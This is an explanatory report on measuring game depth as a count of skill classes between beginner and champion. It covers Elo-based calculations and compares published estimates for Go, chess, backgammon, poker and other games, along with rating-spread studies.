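# Game Depth: Counting the Skill Levels Between Beginner and World Champion

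## What a skill class is and how depth is counted

A game's depth is the number of distinct skill levels between a beginner and the best player in the world. The usual way to count them is to imagine a chain of players from beginner to champion, in which each player beats the one below with the same probability, often 75%. The depth is the number of steps in the chain. Tic-tac-toe has perhaps one step, since there is little to learn. Chess has somewhere between ten and fifteen, and Go has well over fifteen in most published counts.

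People want a number for depth because the usual measures of a game's complexity reveal little about how hard it is for humans. Computer scientists sort games into complexity classes by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the board. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) points out that these classes cannot separate two board sizes of the same game, and that an arbitrary board size makes no sense for chess. The number of possible positions is also a poor guide to how long a game takes to learn. A chain of players requires only that a game have winners and losers, so in principle it puts chess, backgammon and poker on one scale. It also measures the distance that a learner or a computer program has to cover. If one step meant the same thing in every game, the time that programs needed to cross the human range in chess would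 be some guide to the time they would need in other games.

### Elo ratings and the size of a step

The count uses the rating system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. After enough games, the ratings settle at values that predict results fairly accurately. The prediction is an expected score, the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. An expected score of 75% can mean three wins and one loss in every four games, or equal numbers of wins and draws with no losses.

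Write D for the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. The stronger player's expected score p is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 0 this gives one half. With D = 200 it gives 76%, and with D = 400 it gives 91%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every chess player's rating would leave all the predictions the same. A rating of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and a 2000 in chess can't be compared with a 2000 in another game. But in any game whose results follow the formula, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player scores 76%, which gives some hope of comparing games by depth.

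Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, list the requirements for any formula that turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning: the chance must rise with the difference, it must approach certainty as the difference grows without limit, and the two players' chances must add up to one. Many curves meet these requirements, and the logistic curve above is by far the most popular. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, although Ernst Zermelo had described it in 1929. However, Cauwet and colleagues conclude from their experiments with game programs that it fits poorly when the gap in strength is large.

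To find the gap that belongs to a given win threshold, turn the formula round. From p = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) it follows that (1 − p)/p = 10^(−D/400), and so

D = 400 · log10( p / (1 − p) )

For a threshold of 60%, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, its logarithm is 0.176, and the gap is 70 points. For 75%, p/(1 − p) is 3 and the gap is 191 points, which chess players round to 200. Jerdee and Newman simplify the algebra by using a threshold of about 73.1%, where the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals 1 and the gap is 174 points. The 75% gap, which is one class, is about 2.7 times the 60% gap, so a 60% threshold gives a count about 2.7 times as high as a 75% threshold over the same range of skill.

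The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, which are 3 to 1 for a player who scores 75%. On the logistic curve the odds multiply along a chain, so a player two classes up has odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and a player three classes up has 27 to 1, or 96%. After eleven steps of 200 points the odds are about 316,000 to 1. Nobody can measure a gap that large by having the two players play each other, because the weaker one would hardly ever score, so in practice it is measured through players in between.

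### Go ranks

Go players have their own ranking system, which is much older than Elo's. A beginner starts at about 30 kyu and moves down to 1 kyu while improving. The next rank is 1 dan, and the numbers rise from there. One rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. An 8 kyu who starts with three stones should therefore have a roughly even game against a 5 kyu.

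Go ranks are measured in head starts, and the number of ranks in a skill class depends on the player's level. Cauwet and colleagues report figures that S. Ravera drew from the European Go Federation's database, where 100 points make one rank. To win 75% of their games, players between 20 and 6 kyu need a lead of 400 points, those between 5 and 3 kyu need 300, those between 2 kyu and 3 dan need 200, and those between 4 and 6 dan need 100. A class is therefore four ranks wide near the bottom of the ladder and one rank wide near the top, presumably because strong players are steadier and a small edge decides more of their games. Because the width varies, one can't count classes by dividing a span of European Go ratings by 191, as one can with chess ratings.

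### Robertie's chain and Mérő's class unit

Bill Robertie, twice world champion at backgammon, came to the count by way of an argument about luck. Players often ask what percentage of backgammon is skill. In The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), a slightly altered version of his original article, he calls this a bad question, because he can think of no experiment that would show 20% to be a better answer than 10%. He proposes a different experiment:

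1. Take the best player in the world.
2. Find someone whom that player beats 75% of the time. The difference between the two is one "skill differential".
3. Find someone whom the second player beats 75% of the time. That makes another skill differential.
4. Go on in this way until the chain reaches an absolute beginner.
5. Count the skill differentials. The total is the "complexity number" of the game.

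Robertie calls a skill class a "skill differential" and a game's depth its "complexity number." Roulette has a depth of zero because no one beats anyone at it 75% of the time. For games with dice or cards, Robertie applied the 75% threshold to a long match instead of a single game, which changes the depth considerably.

Robertie did this as a thought experiment, without lining up any players. For chess, he divided the rating scale, which runs from about zero for a complete beginner to about 2800 for the champion, into steps of 200 points and got 14. For backgammon, he extrapolated some existing rating systems downward to include beginners and called the result an intelligent guess.

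His threshold was also looser at first. In *Backgammon*, Bray (1995) described the procedure to readers of the *Independent* as a chain in which each player beat the next 70 to 75% of the time, and Jerdee and Newman give the same range. The exact threshold affects the count. A 70% threshold corresponds to 147 points and a 75% threshold to 191, so a scale of 2,800 points holds 19 steps at 70% and not quite 15 at 75%.

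Robertie's article must date from about early 1992, although Jerdee and Newman date it to 1980, as do Cauwet and colleagues in their reference list. It appeared in *Inside Backgammon*, volume 2, number 1, and the magazine did not exist in 1980. Bray (1998), in *R.I.P. Inside Backgammon, 1991–1999*, puts the magazine's launch at the start of 1991. The publisher's page for back issues, The Gammon Press' *Inside Backgammon 1993*, gives 1993 as the year of volume 3, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, cites the second number of volume 2 as 1992. Robertie's ceiling of 2800 for chess also fits the later date, since Garry Kasparov had that rating in 1990 and nobody had it in 1980.

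The correction moves Robertie's publication to after that of László Mérő, a Hungarian writer on psychology and artificial intelligence. Mérő's *Észjárások* (1989), published in English in 1990 as *Ways of Thinking*, discusses the subject in a chapter on artificial intelligence. His index has entries for "class difference" and "depth, of fields", which suggests that he had more than board games in mind. The computer scientist and chess master Ken Regan set out the definition in a blog post, *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). One class unit is the gap at which the better player can expect 75% of the points in a match, and a game's depth is the number of such units between an ordinary adult beginner and the human world champion.

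Mérő uses the same step as Robertie but starts the chain at a different point. Robertie starts with an absolute beginner, whom he places at about zero on the chess scale, while Mérő starts with an ordinary adult who has taken up the game. Regan puts that adult at 600, a figure he agrees with but took from a discussion of Mérő's book that he saw in the 1990s and did not keep. American chess ratings formally go down to 100, a floor that matters mostly for schoolchildren. Two people who agree about the game itself can therefore differ by about 600 points, or three classes, in what they mean by "beginner".

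Game designers know a looser version of this idea from J. Mark Thompson's essay *Defining the Abstract*, written around 2000. Thompson says a game has depth if "human beings are capable of playing at many different levels of expertise". If players in class 1 regularly lose to those in class 2, who regularly lose to those in class 3, and so on up to class n, then n measures the depth. He gives no figure for "regularly". Two of his other points apply to any version of the count. First, a game needs a large following before anyone can measure its depth, so a new game may be very deep without anyone being able to tell. Second, depth depends on what people know. Once they have a usable method for finding the best move in every position, as they do for Nim, the game loses all its depth, even though its rules haven't changed.

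### The formal definition

All three versions leave open which players can be in the chain. Cauwet and colleagues make the set of players, S, part of the definition. They define a game's depth as the largest number of players p1, p2, p3 and so on that can be picked from S so that each has at least a 60% chance of beating the next.

A game's depth depends on which people or programs are in S, so S must be stated. Suppose that S contains every possible player, and that players can use their early moves to encode a number, for example in the positions of the first few stones in Go. Then S includes a family of players who each encode a different number, read the opponent's, and resign if the opponent's is lower. Player 1 beats player 2 almost every time, player 2 beats player 3, and so on. If the opening moves can carry b bits of information, the chain has 2^b members, even though all of them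 are very bad at Go. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense without a restriction on the players. They also note that a contest over who was born first is extremely deep by this definition.

The distance from the best player to the worst tends to grow with the number of players in the sample, so Jerdee and Newman instead count the steps between a typical pair of competitors. They call the result depth of competition.

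Cauwet and colleagues also define playing-level complexity, which is the rating of the strongest player in the set minus the rating of the weakest. It measures depth in Elo points, without dividing it into steps. It can be calculated by adding up the rating gaps between neighbours in the chain, or from the results of the strongest player against the weakest. The two methods would agree if the Elo formula held exactly, but they gave different results in the experiments. Cauwet and colleagues prefer the sum of the small gaps, which stays closer to depth.

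To convert one measure into the other, assume that the Elo formula holds and that S contains a player at every rating between the two ends. Each link in the longest chain is then exactly 70.4 points long, and

depth at 60% = 1 + the whole part of (playing-level complexity / 70.4)

The formula adds 1 because the definition counts players, and a chain of ten steps has eleven players. The paper is inconsistent about this. It prints the formula once with the 1 and once without, and it converts a playing-level complexity of 270.73 for Chinese Dark Chess into a depth of 3.84 by dividing by 70.4, without adding 1. Robertie and Mérő count steps. The difference of one matters mainly for shallow games.

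If the set has gaps in strength, the chain is shorter than the formula gives, because some links have to span a larger difference in strength than necessary. For example, Ravera allowed only whole ranks in his chain for Go, so a player of strength 1.4 dan could not fill a gap. Cauwet and colleagues think his count is probably too low for this reason.

### Chess, worked through

In chess, the count depends heavily on the beginner's rating and the threshold that defines a class. If the beginner is Mérő's adult at 600 and the champion is at 2800, the playing-level complexity is 2800 − 600 = 2,200 points. Dividing by 200 gives the 11 classes that Regan reports, and dividing by the exact 190.8 gives 11.5. At a threshold of 60%, each step is 70.4 points, so the same span contains 31.2 steps. If the beginner is instead at Robertie's zero, the span is 2,800 points, which makes 14 classes of 200 points,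 14.7 of 190.8 points, or 39.8 steps at 60%.

| Win threshold | Points per step | Steps from 600 to 2800 | Steps from 0 to 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.4 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| 73.1% | 173.7 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| 75%, exact | 190.8 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| 75%, rounded in chess practice | 200 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

Rounding 191 to 200 lowers the count by half a class or a little more, and the choice of beginner changes it by three classes. The threshold has a larger effect than either, since lowering it from 75% to 60% nearly triples the count even though the players and their results are the same.

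The formal definition counts players and takes only whole steps. It gives chess a depth of 32 starting from a rating of 600 and 40 starting from zero. Robertie also gives Go a depth of 40, using steps of 75%. The two figures of 40 are based on different thresholds, so they don't show that chess and Go are equally deep.

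## Expert estimates for Go, chess and other games

The usual figures for the depth of games come from a few short lists. Mérő published figures for chess and Go in 1989, Robertie published a longer list a few years later, and Cauwet and colleagues compiled another in 2015. Go comes first in all of them, but it is less than twice as deep as chess in Mérő's figures and nearly three times as deep in Robertie's.

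The table below compares the counts. Mérő has two columns because Regan, in *The New Chess World Champion*, remembers figures quite different from those in the Hungarian edition of Mérő's book. The sign ≥ marks a lower bound, and a dash means there is no figure.

| | Robertie, The Gammon Press | Mérő, Hungarian edition | Mérő from memory, *The New Chess World Champion* | Cauwet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
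| Win threshold | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% by definition |
| Contest | Four to five hours of play | One game | One game | One game |
| Weakest player | Absolute beginner, about 0 in chess | Complete beginner | Adult beginner, 600 in chess | Beginner |
| Strongest player | World's best | World champion | World champion, 2800 in chess | Highest rating found |
| Unit | Steps | Steps | Steps | Players in the chain |
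| Go | 40 | 13–15 | 25 | ≥40 |
| Chess | 14 | 8 or more | 11 | ≥16 |
| Shogi | – | – | 14 | ≥11 |
| Bridge | – | – | 11 | – |
| Scrabble | 10 | – | – | – |
| Checkers | 8 | – | 10 | ≥8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | – | 10 | ≥4 |
| Poker | 8 | – | – | ≥1 |

Cauwet and colleagues also list Chinese chess and Go on the small 9×9 board, each with a depth of at least 14. The team video game League of Legends has at least 10, and the card games Magic: The Gathering and Urban Rivals have at least 3 each.

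### Ratings, experience and memory

Robertie admits that his list is partly guesswork. In his article for The Gammon Press, he warns that, of the games on it, he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em. His counts for chess and backgammon start from ratings. For Go, Scrabble and checkers he cites no ratings and claims no experience, so it is unclear where those counts, including the 40 for Go, come from. He wouldn't guess at gin rummy or Othello, and he left out bridge because it isn't a two-player game.

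His list has also changed over the years. When Bray printed it in 1995, poker had 10 classes instead of 8, blackjack had 2, craps had 0.001 and lotteries had 0.0000001. The craps figure can't be a count of steps in a chain of players. If it means a fraction of a class, it is about a fifth of an Elo point, which would give the world's best craps player an expected score of 50.03% against the worst. A difference that small would be very hard to measure, so the entry probably just means that craps involves almost no skill.

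Mérő took more care over the method. He describes building the chain up from a complete beginner, but in practice he used players' existing ratings and grades as a shortcut. He calls the 75% threshold arbitrary and says 60% or 90% would have suited his argument equally well. He chose 75% because named chess grades, such as second class and first class, are about that far apart.

He gets 13 to 15 classes from the grades of Go players. His range for chess begins at 8. He calls the difference surprisingly large and says the measurement confirms what people who know both games had only felt.

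Among team sports, Mérő thinks ice hockey and basketball are much deeper than football, because more skill classes separate a team picked from an ordinary school class from the world champions. In his example, the tenth-best football team in the world has a far better chance against the champions than the tenth-best basketball team has. He suspects this difference disappears between individual footballers and basketball players, but he calls this a hasty estimate and says he hasn't measured it.

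Regan's figures are harder to assess. He took his list from a discussion of the book and qualifies it with "if I recall correctly." His figure of 25 classes for Go is 10 more than the highest figure in the Hungarian text. He cites the 1990 English edition, which may have had different numbers, or the people discussing the book may have added their own. Either way, 25 is weak evidence about both Go and what Mérő thought.

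Regan and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman have had similar chess ratings for four decades. When they played shogi, the Japanese form of chess, Kaufman gave Regan a head start of a rook and a bishop and beat him easily. Kaufman then said that the world champion could probably give him the same head start and win. In chess, Regan would be fairly confident of beating anyone who gave him a head start of just a bishop.

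The story suggests many skill levels, but it can't be converted into a number of classes. A captured piece in shogi changes sides and can return to the board, so the player with the head start can't win by trading off the remaining pieces, as a chess player would. The same handicap is therefore probably worth less in shogi than in chess. Regan remembers shogi as three classes deeper than chess, while Cauwet and colleagues list it five levels below. Their figure is a lower bound, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but treating the list as a ranking would reverse Regan's order.

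The list by Cauwet and colleagues draws on several kinds of evidence:

- For chess, they subtract a beginner's rating from the highest rating and get a range of 2,300 points.
- For 9×9 Go, the range is about 2,200 points, from a program that moves at random to the best program on a server where programs play each other at five minutes a side. They use programs because the best ones were about as good as the best humans on the small board.
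- For League of Legends, the range is 1,650 points, from the ratings at the end of the game's second season.
- For Chinese chess, they rely on the rating of one strong player, Xiu Innchuan, who stood at 2683.
- For poker, they cite posts that Ashley Griffiths wrote to a mailing list about computer Go in October 2011.

Cauwet and colleagues' figures differ most from Robertie's for backgammon and poker. He gives both games 8, while they give backgammon 4 and poker 1 or 2. Converting his figures to their 60% threshold would widen the gap, since 8 classes are nearly 22 steps at 60%. The most likely explanation is that Robertie has his players compete for hours, while a single game or hand leaves much more to luck.

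Ratings support the counts for chess and Mérő's count for Go, and they partly support Robertie's count for backgammon. The rest of the evidence is mostly judgement or memory. Even where ratings exist, few lists include many people who have just learned the rules.

### How Ravera counted the levels in Go

S. Ravera posted the most detailed published derivation for Go to a French Go mailing list, and Cauwet and colleagues reproduce it. Ravera's scale runs from a beginner at 20 kyu, or 100 points on the European scale, to the strongest players, the 9 dans in the European database, at 2,900 points. He used the class widths described earlier and rounded every step to whole ranks.

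| Part of the chain | Steps | Points per step | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu, 16 kyu, 12 kyu, 8 kyu, 4 kyu | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 4 kyu, 1 kyu | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 kyu, 2 dan, 4 dan | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 dan, 5 dan, 6 dan, 7 dan, 8 dan, 9 dan | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Whole chain | 12 | | 2,800 |

The chain has 13 players and so 12 steps. The lower half of the scale, from 100 to 1,500 points, covers only three and a half steps, while the last 500 points cover five. Fixed classes 400 points wide would divide the whole scale into 7, and classes 100 points wide would divide it into 28.

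Cauwet and colleagues multiply Ravera's count of 13 by 2.7 to convert it from a 75% threshold to their own threshold of 60%, and get 35. They then raise this to 40 because Ravera's restriction to whole ranks probably makes his count too low, and because a set of Elo ratings from the Go wiki Sensei's Library gave them a few more levels. They add that 40 is also the number in Robertie's article.

There are two problems with this. The smaller is that the factor of 2.7 applies to steps, and Ravera's chain has only 12. Multiplying 12 by 2.71 gives 32.5 steps, so the longest chain at 60% would have 33 players, not 35. The larger problem is the comparison with Robertie, whose 40 steps are at 75%, equivalent to about 108 steps at 60%. His figure for Go therefore implies a range of skill 2.8 times as wide as the other figure does and can't confirm it, although the two numbers look the same.

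### The mismatch between Go and chess

The list's count for Go uses a 60% win rate, but its count for chess does not. Dividing a chess range of 2,300 points by 70.4 gives 32.7 steps, so chess has a depth of 33 by the paper's formula, but the list gives 16. The same mismatch appears in the other games for which Cauwet and colleagues print a rating range. The last two columns below, which are not in the paper, apply the logistic formula to their ranges.

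| Game | Rating range | Depth in the list | Players in the chain at 60% | Steps at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2,300 | ≥16 | 33 | 12.1 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 2,200 | ≥14 | 32 | 11.5 |
| League of Legends | 1,650 | ≥10 | 24 | 8.6 |
| Urban Rivals | 550 | ≥3 | 8 | 2.9 |

No single threshold produces the depths in the list. Dividing each game's rating range by its listed depth gives 144 points per step for chess, 157 for 9×9 Go, 165 for League of Legends and 183 for Urban Rivals. These steps correspond to thresholds between 70% and 74%. Perhaps the depths began as rough counts like Robertie's, whose original threshold was 70 to 75%, and nobody converted them when the paper adopted 60%.

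Chinese chess shows the problem most clearly. Its listed depth of 14 almost certainly comes from dividing Xiu Innchuan's rating of 2683 by the 191 points of a class, which gives 14.06. With a 60% threshold, the same rating measured from zero would give a depth of 39. Go's listed depth is 40, so the two games would be almost level if both used the same threshold.

Every figure in Cauwet and colleagues' list is a lower bound, so the entry of 16 for chess is still true if the game has 33 levels. But dividing Go's 40 by chess's 16 makes Go look two and a half times as deep, and nearly all of that difference comes from the change of threshold.

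### Both games on one threshold

Each class contains 2.71 steps at 60%, so all the counts for Go and chess can be converted to the same unit. None of the sources does this, and the table below is this report's own calculation from their published figures. It counts steps rather than players, so the 40 players that Cauwet and colleagues give for Go become 39 steps. The last two rows both use their range of 2,300 points for chess.

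| Basis of the count | Go at 75% | Chess at 75% | Go at 60% | Chess at 60% | Go divided by chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robertie | 40 | 14 | 108 | 38 | 2.9 |
| Regan's memory of Mérő | 25 | 11 | 68 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Mérő's Hungarian text | 13–15 | 8 or more | 35–41 | 22 or more | 1.9 at most |
| 40 levels for Go at 60% | 14.4 | 12.1 | 39 | 32.7 | 1.2 |
| Ravera's chain for Go | 12 | 12.1 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 1.0 |

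The ratio of Go's skill levels to those of chess ranges from 1.0 to 2.9. With the paper's own count of 35 levels for Go, the lowest ratio is 1.1, based on 33 levels for chess. The ratio depends on which count of Go's levels one accepts, but not on the threshold, as long as both games use the same one, because changing it scales both counts equally.

The two counts from Go grades agree quite well. Mérő got 13 to 15 classes in 1989, and Ravera got 12 from the European database. If Cauwet and colleagues were right to raise the figure to 40 levels at 60%, the result is 14.4 classes, within Mérő's range. The two much larger counts are Robertie's, which has no derivation, and Regan's, which comes from memory. The evidence therefore favours a figure in the low or middle teens, at least for the part of the ladder that European ranks cover.

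In *Fairy chess and game depth*, Maron defines depth as the difference in Elo rating between the champion and an average player. The paper's estimates are 3,262 points for Go and 1,631 for chess, a ratio of exactly 2. That would be about 17 classes for Go and 8.5 for chess. Shogi, with 2,200 points, would have 11.5, and backgammon and checkers about 6.5 each.

However, Maron gives no source for the ratings, and much of the difference between Go and chess comes from the starting points, since he rates the average chess player at 1200 and the average Go player at 600. If the chess player also started at 600, where Regan puts an adult beginner, the range for chess would be 2,231 points and the ratio would fall to 1.5. Even that comparison assumes that 600 means the same level of experience in both games, which ratings from different games can't show. Maron also doesn't show that the ratings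 of his average Go player and his Go champion, at 3862, are on the same scale. His page therefore adds little to the case that Go is deeper than chess.

### What Ravera's chain leaves out

The figure of 12 is probably too low for Go, because Ravera's chain starts well above a true beginner, ends at the top of the European list rather than at the world champion, and uses only whole ranks.

The bottom of the chain is the easiest to correct. The European system gives everyone weaker than 20 kyu its minimum rating of 100 points, whereas American ranks go down past 30 kyu. Go players in an online discussion estimated an American 30 kyu at about −1000 on the European scale, which is 1,100 points below Ravera's starting point. If classes stay 400 points wide down there, this adds 2.75 classes and raises the total from 12 to nearly 15. Ravera's figures don't cover such weak players, but classes get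 wider toward the bottom of the scale, so the true addition may be smaller.

In the same discussion, *Playing other abstract board games?*, palapiku asks whether there is as much depth between 30 and 20 kyu as between 1 kyu and 9 dan, since the difference in rating is the same. On Ravera's widths there is much less, so equal numbers of ranks are a poor guide to depth in Go. The range from 30 to 20 kyu has fewer than three classes, while his chain takes seven steps from 1 kyu to 9 dan.

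If the Go scale starts lower, the chess scale probably should too. The 2,300-point range puts a chess beginner at around 500 if the champion is at 2800. Robertie puts the absolute beginner at zero, which gives chess 14.7 classes. Starting Go at 30 kyu and chess at zero, the two games are level again, with just under 15 classes each. This doesn't prove that the games are equally deep, because nobody has shown that a 30 kyu Go player and a chess player rated zero have learned equally little. But adding the real beginners only to Go would exaggerate its lead.

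The whole-rank rule matters most near the top, where a class is already as narrow as the rule allows. If a lead of 60 points instead of 100 were enough to win 75% of games among players of 4 dan and above, the 500 points from 4 dan to 9 dan would contain eight classes, not five. Ravera's statistics also stop at 6 dan, and his last three steps assume that one rank still makes one class. If the strongest players are even steadier than 6 dans, he has undercounted there as well.

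The professionals stronger than anyone in Ravera's chain certainly add some depth, and at this level every 100 points is worth at least a class, but the number of classes they can plausibly add is limited. With the real beginners included, the chain has about 15 classes, so reaching Regan's figure of 25 would take another 10. On the logistic curve, the world champion would then have odds of about 59,000 to 1 against a European 9 dan. Finer steps between the dan ranks might supply three of the missing classes, but the odds would still be about 2,000 to 1. Reaching Robertie's 40 would take 25 more classes, or 22 with the finer steps, and the odds would be in the billions. A few extra classes at the top would make Go moderately deeper than chess, perhaps by a quarter or a third. Making it two or three times as deep would take a far larger gap among the best players.

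## What rating records show about the spread of human skill

Most published counts of depth combine a few ratings with a lot of judgement. Federations and websites now hold the results of millions of games, which show how far apart players are in skill without anyone picking out a chain of players by hand. Go also has more levels than chess in these records, though its lead is much smaller than in Robertie's count. The size of the lead depends heavily on who is in the records and where the scale starts.

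### Standard deviation as a measure of skill

The largest comparison came from a legal question. Many countries restrict gambling on games that depend mainly on chance, so courts need a way to identify them. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, propose measuring the spread of players' ratings. In a game of pure chance, past results don't predict future ones, so everyone's rating stays close to the average. The more a game depends on skill, the further apart the ratings of good and bad players are.

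Every player starts at zero, and each match changes the rating as follows:

new rating = old rating + k · (actual score − expected score)

The expected score comes from the usual logistic formula, and k sets how fast ratings move. Chess federations choose k by rules of thumb, but Duersch and colleagues calculate the k that minimizes the squared prediction errors for each game. They get 57 for chess, 5.7 for backgammon and 4.9 for poker, so beating an equal opponent raises a player's rating by 28.5 points in chess and by less than 3 in the other two. They measure skill by the standard deviation of the final ratings, which is roughly how far a typical player is from the average.

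The chess data are 4.25 million tournament games from 2000 to 2016, played by 235,110 people. The poker data are 194,032 two-player Texas Hold'em tournaments, each with a $3.50 entry fee. Data for backgammon, a competitive version of Tetris and several other games come from a European website where people play for money.

Courts usually ask whether a game is more than 50% chance, so Duersch and colleagues also built a game that is arguably half chance. They picked half of the games in the chess records at random and replaced each result with a coin toss, allowing for draws at the usual rate. They class any game with a narrower spread than this "50%-chess" as mainly chance.

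The table gives their results for all players and for "regulars", who played at least 100 matches. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest ratings divided by 191, the number of points in a class.

| Game | Standard deviation, all players | Standard deviation, regulars | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Classes from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 123 | 188 | −685 | 945 | 8.5 |
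| Tetris | 52 | 85 | −371 | 374 | 3.9 |
| 50%-chess | 28 | 56 | −206 | 313 | 2.7 |
| Rummy | 15 | 47 | −137 | 122 | 1.4 |
| Backgammon | 12 | 36 | −120 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Poker | 6 | 31 | −99 | 124 | 1.2 |

Chess has by far the widest spread. To make the spread in chess as narrow as in poker, Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three games in four with coin tosses. The 8.5 classes for chess are fewer than Mérő or Robertie counted, as one would expect from tournament records, since few people enter a tournament when they have just learned the rules. The figures for backgammon and poker are very low partly because the contest is a single short match.

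*Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty* rejects the 50% benchmark as arbitrary because weaker players sometimes win at chess, so chess isn't a game of pure skill. Duersch and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a purer game of skill would raise the benchmark and the games now below it would still be below it. The dispute hardly matters for counting skill classes, which requires only the ratings.

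### Why short records make games look shallow

A player's rating starts at zero and can't move far in a few matches. The median poker player in the data played one match and so finished about 2.5 points from zero, regardless of ability. The median chess player played 11 games, each of which could move the rating nearly 12 times as far as a poker match could. Among all players, the spread of ratings in chess is therefore 10 times as wide as in backgammon and 20 times as wide as in poker, but among regular players it is only 5 or 6 times as wide as in the other two games.

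The cut-off for regulars also affects the measured spread. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, analysed nearly the same set of poker tournaments, counted anyone with at least 25 matches as a regular, and found a standard deviation of 23 points. The spread for the same game is 6, 23 or 31 points depending on whether the minimum is one match, 25 or 100.

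In a game with a lot of luck, even 100 matches may be too few for ratings to spread out fully. 50%-chess provides a check, because the amount of skill in it is known. In real chess, a regular scores 74.7% against another regular rated one standard deviation lower. If a coin decides half of their games, the better player should score 62.4%, which corresponds to a gap of 88 points. Wider gaps shrink by more, so the standard deviation for all regulars should fall from 188 to roughly 80, but the measured figure is 56. With a small k, ratings spread out slowly, and many regulars stop playing before their ratings have settled. The figures for backgammon and poker are probably too low for the same reason.

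### The spread in Go

Duersch and colleagues published a revised version of the study in the *European Economic Review* in 2020. Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020) reports that the standard deviation is now over 170 for chess, 45 for 50%-chess, and no more than 30 for poker and the German card game skat. It also says that Go involves even more skill than chess, but gives no number.

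According to figures quoted from the published version in an online discussion, a player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 83.3% of the time in Go, 72.9% in chess and 53.6% in backgammon. Under the logistic formula, these percentages correspond to rating differences of 279, 172 and 25 points. The chess figure matches the university's "over 170", which is some reason to trust the other two. By these figures, the spread in Go is 1.6 times the spread in chess.

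If beginners and champions stood the same number of standard deviations apart in both games, Go would also be 1.6 times as deep, which is within the range given by the published counts. But a wide spread of ratings can come from the game or from its players. A federation that signs up whole school classes will have a wider range of ratings than one whose members are all keen adults. Duersch and colleagues note that if every chess player were equally good, their method would classify chess as a game of pure chance.

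### Two typical players instead of the best and worst

Jerdee and Newman accept that the result depends on the players, which is why they speak of depth of competition and not depth of game. Their model gives each player a score and predicts the result from the difference s between two scores:

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

The parameter α represents luck, as if a coin flip decided a fraction α of the contests and skill decided the rest. With α at 0.2, even an infinitely good player would lose one contest in ten. The other parameter, β, is the depth of competition. Jerdee and Newman scale the scores so that two typical competitors are one unit apart, which makes β the number of 73% steps between them.

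The model was fitted to 15 data sets from sports, games and social hierarchies. Among animals, a contest might be one animal threatening another, which then backs down. Eight of the results follow, all measured in steps at 73%.

| Competition | Competitors | Typical pair | Best to worst | Typical pair, model without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 587 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| NBA basketball | 240 | 1.01 | 3.7 | 0.83 |
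| Online chess | 917 | 1.17 | 4.2 | 1.04 |
| Professional men's tennis | 1,272 | 1.44 | 5.9 | 1.34 |
| International men's football | 1,976 | 1.73 | 5.0 | 1.58 |
| Captive baboons | 53 | 13.2 | 39 | 9.4 |
| Captive mice | 30 | 26.5 | 72 | 2.1 |
| Captive hyenas | 29 | 100.6 | 246 | 9.8 |

The table's order makes sense only as a comparison of these particular groups, since hardly anyone would say that football has more levels of skill than chess. The football data cover national teams of every standard, with each team counted separately for each year, while the basketball data cover a single elite league. The table also reverses Mérő's order for the two sports, but this doesn't prove him wrong, because his range began with ordinary school teams.

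The chess sample is also a selected group. Jerdee and Newman took games played on the website Lichess in 2016, kept only players with at least 200 games, and drew 5% of those at random. Most people who try chess and give up never reach 200 games, so the bottom of the human range is largely missing. The 1.17 steps between a typical pair of players equal 203 Elo points, which implies a standard deviation of about 144. Duersch and colleagues found standard deviations of 123 for all tournament players and 188 for regulars. The two studies' estimates of how much active chess players differ are therefore fairly close, although one has a headline figure of about 1 and the other of over 100.

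Jerdee and Newman suggest that sports and games measure as shallow because people prefer even matches, which are more fun to play and watch. The model accounts for each opponent's strength, so even matches don't narrow the ratings by themselves. But the ratings do shrink if strong and weak players never meet, because the best players in each group then win most of their games and end up with similar ratings. Duersch and colleagues think occasional games between the groups are enough to prevent this. Some players also prefer uneven matches. In Duersch and colleagues' poker data, opponents were on average five standard deviations apart, compared with about one in chess, because poker players make money by finding weaker opponents.

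Jerdee and Newman also left out drawn games, which made up 10 to 30% of the results in chess and football. Leaving out draws makes gaps in skill look larger than they are, so it can't be a reason for the low figure for chess. A player who wins 60% of games, draws 30% and loses 10% has an expected score of 75%. Without the draws, that rises to 86%.

The very large depths for animals depend on the luck parameter, α. Suppose a dominant mouse beats nearly every other mouse but occasionally loses to one near the bottom. Without luck in the model, those losses imply that the two mice are fairly close together. Including luck allows the losses to be flukes, so the estimated gap can be dozens of steps. Fixing α at zero lowers the depth from 26.5 to 2.1 for mice and from about 100 to under 10 for hyenas. For chess, the depth changes only from 1.17 to 1.04, so the conclusions about games don't depend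 on whether the model includes luck.

### More players, better champions

Jerdee and Newman object that best-to-worst counts grow with the number of players. If skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of 1,000 players is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Each tenfold increase in the number of players adds about half a standard deviation.

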